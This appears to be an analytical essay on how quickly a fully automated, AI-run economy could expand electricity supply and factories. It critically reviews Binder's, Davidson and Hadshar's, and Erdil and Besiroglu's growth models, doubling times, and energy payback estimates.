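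If the surge came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. AI 2027 projects a million robots a month in 2028. Much of the disagreement arises because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Still, even a superintelligent manager would have to wait for the first new factories and reducer plants, so AI 2027's date looks too early.

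### Faster factories and faster power plants

Building a solar farm faster delivers the same power sooner. Building panel factories faster lets the supply of panels grow at a higher rate. If factory output doubles every *T* years and a solar farm takes *b* years to build, the capacity in use at time *t* is proportional to

$$2^{(t-b)/T}$$

Suppose solar panel output doubles every 18 months. Cutting the construction of solar farms from 12 months to three brings capacity online nine months earlier, which is half a doubling time. Capacity at any later date is then about 1.4 times as high, but the growth rate stays the same. If faster factory construction instead cuts the doubling time to nine months, panel output grows 256-fold in six years rather than 16-fold.

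*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder, suggests that robots could build a factory in three to six months, compared with one to two years for most factories today. Its example of six-month construction is Tesla's Shanghai car factory, "built in 168 days." But Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports that those were working days, which would be nearly eight months with five-day weeks. Denain and Rivière also give eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019) gives ten until the factory was ready for production. The factory also began by assembling cars largely from imported parts.

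A more detailed estimate can treat each kind of building and machine separately, assuming no regulatory delays and the fastest physical work anyone has demonstrated. Under these assumptions, a large transformer takes about 3 months, an airliner's frame 9 to 12 months, and a ship's hull about 12 months. Round-the-clock robot crews and prefabrication might cut the time needed to commission smelters, refineries and chip plants to a third of what it is today, though furnace linings and concrete would still need time to cure.

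Combining the best time for every step gives an optimistic estimate, because record projects often had easy sites and suppliers that prioritized them. But human workers set all these records, and robots may eventually beat them.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) finds that a fully automated economy would double in well under two years, even with construction delays. In Binder's model, cutting the construction time for buildings and other structures from four years to six months shortens the doubling time only from about 17 months to 12. Faster construction has diminishing returns because a growing economy also needs time to make the steel and machines that go into new factories.

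Building solar factories faster would add little power over the next few years, because the world already has more of them than it can use. Faster grid connections and commissioning would add more.

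## How fast a fully automated economy could expand its power supply

If machines could do all physical and mental work, the United States could double its electricity supply in about four years and again in another two, according to Binder. The first doubling would add about 130 average gigawatts a year, more than the world added in 2025.

Companies can buy more machines but can't manufacture the workers to run them, so they gain little by building factories much faster than the workforce grows. People therefore consume about four-fifths of economic output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once factories can make robots and computers that do the work, their owners can put most of the output into building more factories, and growth compounds.

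### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this growth to come in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, watching and advising them through phones. Then robots replace the workers, and groups of factories can build copies of themselves. Finally, microscopic machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

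The first stage needs no new hardware, so it could start soonest. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold. They allow a factor of two for making every worker as good as the best, three for running every firm as well as the best, and two for office workers moving into manual jobs. These factors multiply to 12, which they round down. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen within a few years.

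For electricity, a tenfold gain looks far too high. Power plants employ few people, and good management can't push a plant past its nameplate capacity. During the Second World War, American utilities generated 42% more electricity per unit of capacity, and they started with a lot of idle capacity. Other industries would also need much more power and steel to raise their output tenfold. The factors behind the tenfold figure probably overlap too, since the best firms tend to employ the best workers.

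For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the robots and their factories would take to double, using two methods. One compares what manufacturers produce with what they own. In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value. (The paper prints both figures as billions.) If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, they would double their capital in

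$$\frac{\$5.4\ \text{trillion}}{\$2.6\ \text{trillion a year}} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}$$

Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less.

Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for robots made in existing factories. Building new factories quickly would cost much more, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labor then brings it back down to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, and at one point give the doubling time as "a few years" instead.

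They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Based on learning rates in other industries, the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Extending the learning curves over a billionfold increase in robots gives a doubling time between a few days and less than a second, but the curves clearly can't hold that far.

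Comparing factories with their output has the same weakness as AI 2027's Tesla example. Both leave out the mines, railways and power stations that supply the factories.

### Input-output tables and a two-sector economy

Input-output tables fill this gap by recording what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Other official tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. Economists can combine these tables to calculate the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

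Consider an economy that makes only electricity and machines, where "machines" includes robots, factories and power plants. Making 100 machines a year takes 100 machines in factories and 25 units of electricity. Each unit of electricity takes 4 machines in power plants. The economy therefore needs 200 machines to make 100 new ones a year, and it grows at a rate of

$$g = \frac{100}{100 + 25 \times 4} = 0.5\ \text{per year}$$

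If 5% of the 200 machines wear out each year, 10 of the 100 new ones are replacements, and the growth rate falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Growth also slows when power plants take more machines to build. Ignoring wear, the rate would be 0.33 if they took twice as many machines, and 1.0 if supplying electricity took none.

The economy can grow this fast only with the right mix of industries. If 50 of the 200 machines were in power plants, they would produce 12.5 units of electricity, enough to make only 50 machines a year. Some factories would stand idle until the economy built more power plants.

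With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes

$$(I - A - D)\,x = g\,B\,x$$

Here *x* lists each industry's output and *I* is the identity matrix. For each unit of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the equipment it must replace each year, and *B* the equipment it must own. The solution gives the maximum growth rate *g* and the mix of industries that can sustain it. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69/*g* years. A rate of 0.5 means a doubling time of 1.4 years, or growth of 65% over a year.

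### Doubling in about a year with today's methods

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 American industries, using tables from 2017. In its scenario, machines replace all workers, but nothing else about production changes. The first two columns are for factories that run around the clock except for normal maintenance, and the last column is for factories that never stop.

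| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time with no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Mining and fuel get more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

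Robots hardly slow growth in these estimates because they are cheap compared with the work they do. A robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all day, and a $425,000 share of a data center replaces the mental work of more than a hundred people. In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in these costs lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, which contradicts his statement that it wouldn't affect growth significantly.

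The choice of energy source matters about as much. An economy that kept using fossil fuels could grow at a rate of 0.79, before counting depletion or construction time. The rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Fossil fuels couldn't support many doublings, because building four times as much capital with today's methods would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Burning enough coal instead would do great damage to the climate.

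The table's third row is supposed to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels, but its rate of 0.70 is well above the rates for fully electric economies. The headline doubling time of about a year is therefore too optimistic for an economy that runs on solar or nuclear power. Binder's later estimate for that case, closer to two years than one, fits his results better.

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries and got similar rates for most of them. He couldn't find reliable data for China but told a commenter that he expected somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese production uses more labor and less equipment.

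### The first doubling of electricity supply

The American economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. It produces a lot of health care, shopping and entertainment, but few machine tools. Part 2 of the series estimates how long it would take to change that mix.

A simple version treats the robot economy as a separate sector. It grows at the maximum rate *g*, and the rest of the economy also invests a fraction *f* of GDP in it each year. If producing one year's GDP takes capital worth *k* years of GDP, the robot sector matches the original economy after

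$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gk}{f}\right)$$

years. Take *g* as 0.6 and *k* as 3. If *f* is 13%, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If *f* is only 0.1%, it still doubles in 12.5 years. Cutting investment by more than 99% less than triples the wait, because most of the growth comes from the robot sector's own reinvestment.

The full model covers 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they are small and the growing economy needs much more of their output. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest of the important industries to expand because they are already large and each unit of their output takes a lot of equipment. Demolishing offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

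The table converts the model's results for utilities into average annual growth. A lag is the time between paying for new equipment and being able to use it.

| Case | First doubling | Growth per year | Second doubling | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary working hours, no lag | 4.3 years | 17% | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Round the clock, no lag | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.4 years | 64% |
| Round the clock, half-year lag, 50% of GDP invested | 4.3 years | 17% | 2.3 years | 35% |
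| Round the clock, half-year lag, 30% of GDP invested | 5.3 years | 14% | 3.2 years | 24% |

With plausible lags and savings, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years, which means supply grows by 15% to 19% a year. China's electricity supply grew by just over 15% in its best years and by 11.7% a year over its best decade. The Soviet Union's grew by 20.8% a year for 12 years, but it started at about a thousandth of current US generation. The United States would therefore have to match or beat China's best years for four or five years in a row, with a system nearly three times the size of China's in 2002.

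The second doubling has no real precedent. Soviet power output grew by 33% a year in the 1920s, but it started from almost nothing, and the growth came largely from restarting existing plants.

In gigawatts, the first doubling looks even more demanding. The United States generates 516 average gigawatts, so doubling that in 4.3 years means adding 120 average gigawatts a year, compared with 14 in 2025. If all of it came from gas plants running at 85% of capacity, developers would have to open about 140 GW of plants a year, 2.5 times the record set in 2002. If all of it came from solar, at an American capacity factor of 22%, they would need about 545 GW of panels a year, over three quarters of what the world installed in 2025. Existing factories could make that many panels, but few of those factories are in the United States.

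### Older and cheaper ways to produce

Today's factories use a lot of long-lasting equipment because workers are expensive and loans are cheap. But if a robot economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, and the machine would do almost all of its work after it had become a negligible part of the economy. A cheaper machine that wore out in a few years would be a better investment.

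Part 3 estimates the effect of changing methods without inventing anything new. Binder removes offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, which exist only because people do the work. He also assumes that AI could close about a third of the productivity gap between factories and that companies could use cheaper equipment and more labor.

Older production methods would help a fully automated economy grow much faster. If labor were free, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017, because manufacturers have since replaced so many workers with machines. Binder compared 97 goods across five sets of tables and used a model to select the best year's method for each. A 1947 steel mill might employ ten times as many workers as a modern one, but that hardly matters when the workers are cheap robots.

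Together these changes raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder calls them a "grab bag" and is most confident about the offices. The least reliable part is how far companies could cut the cost of their equipment. The upper limits are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

Part 3 also doesn't recalculate the effect of running out of fossil fuels, which matters even more at these speeds. Without workers' offices and similar costs, the economy could grow at 1.15 a year on today's energy sources, doubling in seven months, but at only 0.48 a year on today's solar technology, doubling in 17 months.

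### Energy payback time

Solar power slows growth because today's panels, cables and factories take so much energy to make. Energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce the energy that was used to build it. Suppose a system delivers power *P* and has a payback time of *T* years. Building it took energy *PT*. If all of its output goes into building more of the same system, it adds *P*/*T* of new power each year, so

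$$g \le \frac{1}{T}, \qquad \text{doubling time} \ge T \ln 2$$

Part 4 gives a payback time of 1.6 years for an electrified economy that uses today's solar technology. The growth rate then can't exceed 0.64 a year, and the doubling time can't be shorter than 1.1 years. Free robots and unlimited copper wouldn't change this, because the limit comes from energy alone.

Energy is also the tightest limit today. Steel mills would need less than three weeks to make as much steel as their own equipment contains, and makers of machine tools would need about a month to make as many machine tools as they use. But if energy were unlimited, the maximum rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because shortages of steel and machine tools would soon become the limit.

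### A solar film that lasts one year

Most of a solar panel's weight is glass, frames and other parts that help it last for decades, and making them takes energy. A fast-growing economy doesn't need panels to last that long, so to estimate how short the payback time could get, Binder designed a system to last one year. The design assumes decades of further engineering but no exotic physics.

The panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over fields. Machines would roll it out on the ground and fix it with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square meter, compared with more than 10 kilograms for ordinary glass panels. It contains two perovskite layers, each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick, that absorb different wavelengths of sunlight. Making a square meter of the film alone would take 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site, it would deliver 40 watts on average and generate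 that much energy in a little over a day.

Most of the energy goes into delivering the power. With iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and a 1,000 km line, the whole system takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the payback time is

$$\frac{900{,}000\ \text{joules}}{1\ \text{joule per second}} = 900{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 10.4\ \text{days}$$

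Cables, converters and the long line account for almost two thirds of this. If users were next to the panels, the payback time would be 4.3 days.

The factories take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so each has made few panels, and each panel has to repay a larger share of its factory. For the 1,000 km system, Binder estimates that this adds 154*g* days to the payback time, where *g* is the growth rate per day. The limit becomes

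$$g\,(10.4 + 154g) = 1$$

which gives a rate of 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Time spent making materials and building factories raises it to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with up to 12 days of delay at each stage of the supply chain, the doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

Several parts of the design are unproven. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but nobody makes them on a large scale. The design assumes that whole panels would reach 25% and that very thin coatings would keep out moisture for a year. The battery's main catalyst would have to last more than 8,000 hours, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds. A simpler catalyst would waste somewhat more energy. With Claude's help, Binder sized the lightest equipment for each of 36 manufacturing steps. Most of it is only modestly lighter than today's,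 but the delivery vehicles would have an energy payback time 19 times shorter than that of today's trucking industry.

The calculation only limits how fast energy supply could grow, so it doesn't prove that a whole economy could double in weeks. Binder says that robots, vehicles and computer chips might be harder to multiply, because they need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing. The power supply also couldn't keep growing this fast for long. If the world's electricity supply doubled every 16 days, it would reach 100 terawatts in under three months, and at that level the design runs short of cesium and iodine.

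### Queues, averages and missing industries

Part 2 begins its timeline when machines can already do every job, but factories would probably automate some jobs years before others. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. The arithmetic is right, but production could grow that much only if people could move and retrain quickly. An accountant couldn't become a high-voltage electrician in a month, although AI instructions might shorten the training.

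The estimates also leave out order queues, such as the wait of more than two years for a large transformer. The omission matters most for the first doubling, when builders would depend on existing factories.

Part 2 limits each industry to the equipment it has, so it captures some of these shortages. But each of its 71 industries averages over many different products. Machinery, for example, includes both gas turbines and farm tractors, and a tractor factory can't cast turbine blades. A shortage of one essential part could slow the construction of power plants even if the machinery industry as a whole had spare capacity.

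One commenter raised this problem for advanced computer chips, which come from a few very complex factories. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that starting more chip factories could make up for their long construction times. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden within a larger industry in his tables. The commenter doubted that money alone could expand such a complex industry quickly. The same doubt applies to the turbine blades and transformer steel needed to expand the power supply.

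Another commenter pointed out that four hours of batteries can't make solar power reliable. Binder agreed, which means the rate of 0.45 for solar in Part 1 is too high for an economy that needs steady power. An engineer argued that growth could be faster, calculating that machines a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks because small machines finish most jobs sooner.

Trade could also change the results in either direction. The model keeps American imports and exports at today's level and assumes the country makes all additional equipment itself. Imports helped South Korea and Pakistan expand much faster than they could have alone, so open trade might speed up the first doubling. If trade broke down, the United States would first have to build its own solar and transformer industries.

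### Demand, research and permits

Most of the large booms in power plant construction ended when demand weakened. One commenter asked who would buy everything if the economy doubled every month. In Binder's models, the main customer is the machine economy, which uses power from new plants to build more factories. Demand therefore lasts only as long as owners keep reinvesting.

Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest their output, because any that consumed it would soon fall behind those that didn't. He also estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. These are good reasons to expect several doublings, though investors have often stopped building long before people had everything they wanted.

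Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether land, energy or capital could keep the world economy from growing by 30% a year. By their figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover only 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that the economy has room to grow at least a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year. But these limits apply to the economy's final size and don't show how fast anyone could build power plants.

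Erdil and Besiroglu argue that China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best year, so growth of 30% a year would only require doubling that record. Growth in China's electricity supply also peaked at about 15% a year. For global electricity supply to grow by 30%, however, the world would have to add 1,090 average gigawatts in the first year, 11 times the increase in 2025, and unlike a single country, it could not import equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu think these bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even.

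The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a different objection, that research productivity is falling sharply, which weakens forecasts that rely on research speeding itself up. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth can still accelerate if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase, including AI workers, multiplies output by at least 1.6. The objection doesn't affect Parts 1 and 2, which assume no new technology, but it matters much more for the one-year solar film, which would take decades of engineering at today's pace.

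None of the models estimates how likely any of this is. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood." Much of the uncertainty is political. Binder argues that rules can delay automation but not stop it, because any country that allowed it would become much richer than those that didn't.

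In Part 2, each year of lag across the economy adds about three years to the first doubling of utilities. If permits and slow construction raised the average lag to two years, the first doubling would take about nine years, assuming this pattern continues and half of GDP is invested. Electricity supply would then grow by about 8% a year, a rate the United States often reached in the 1950s and 1960s with human workers.
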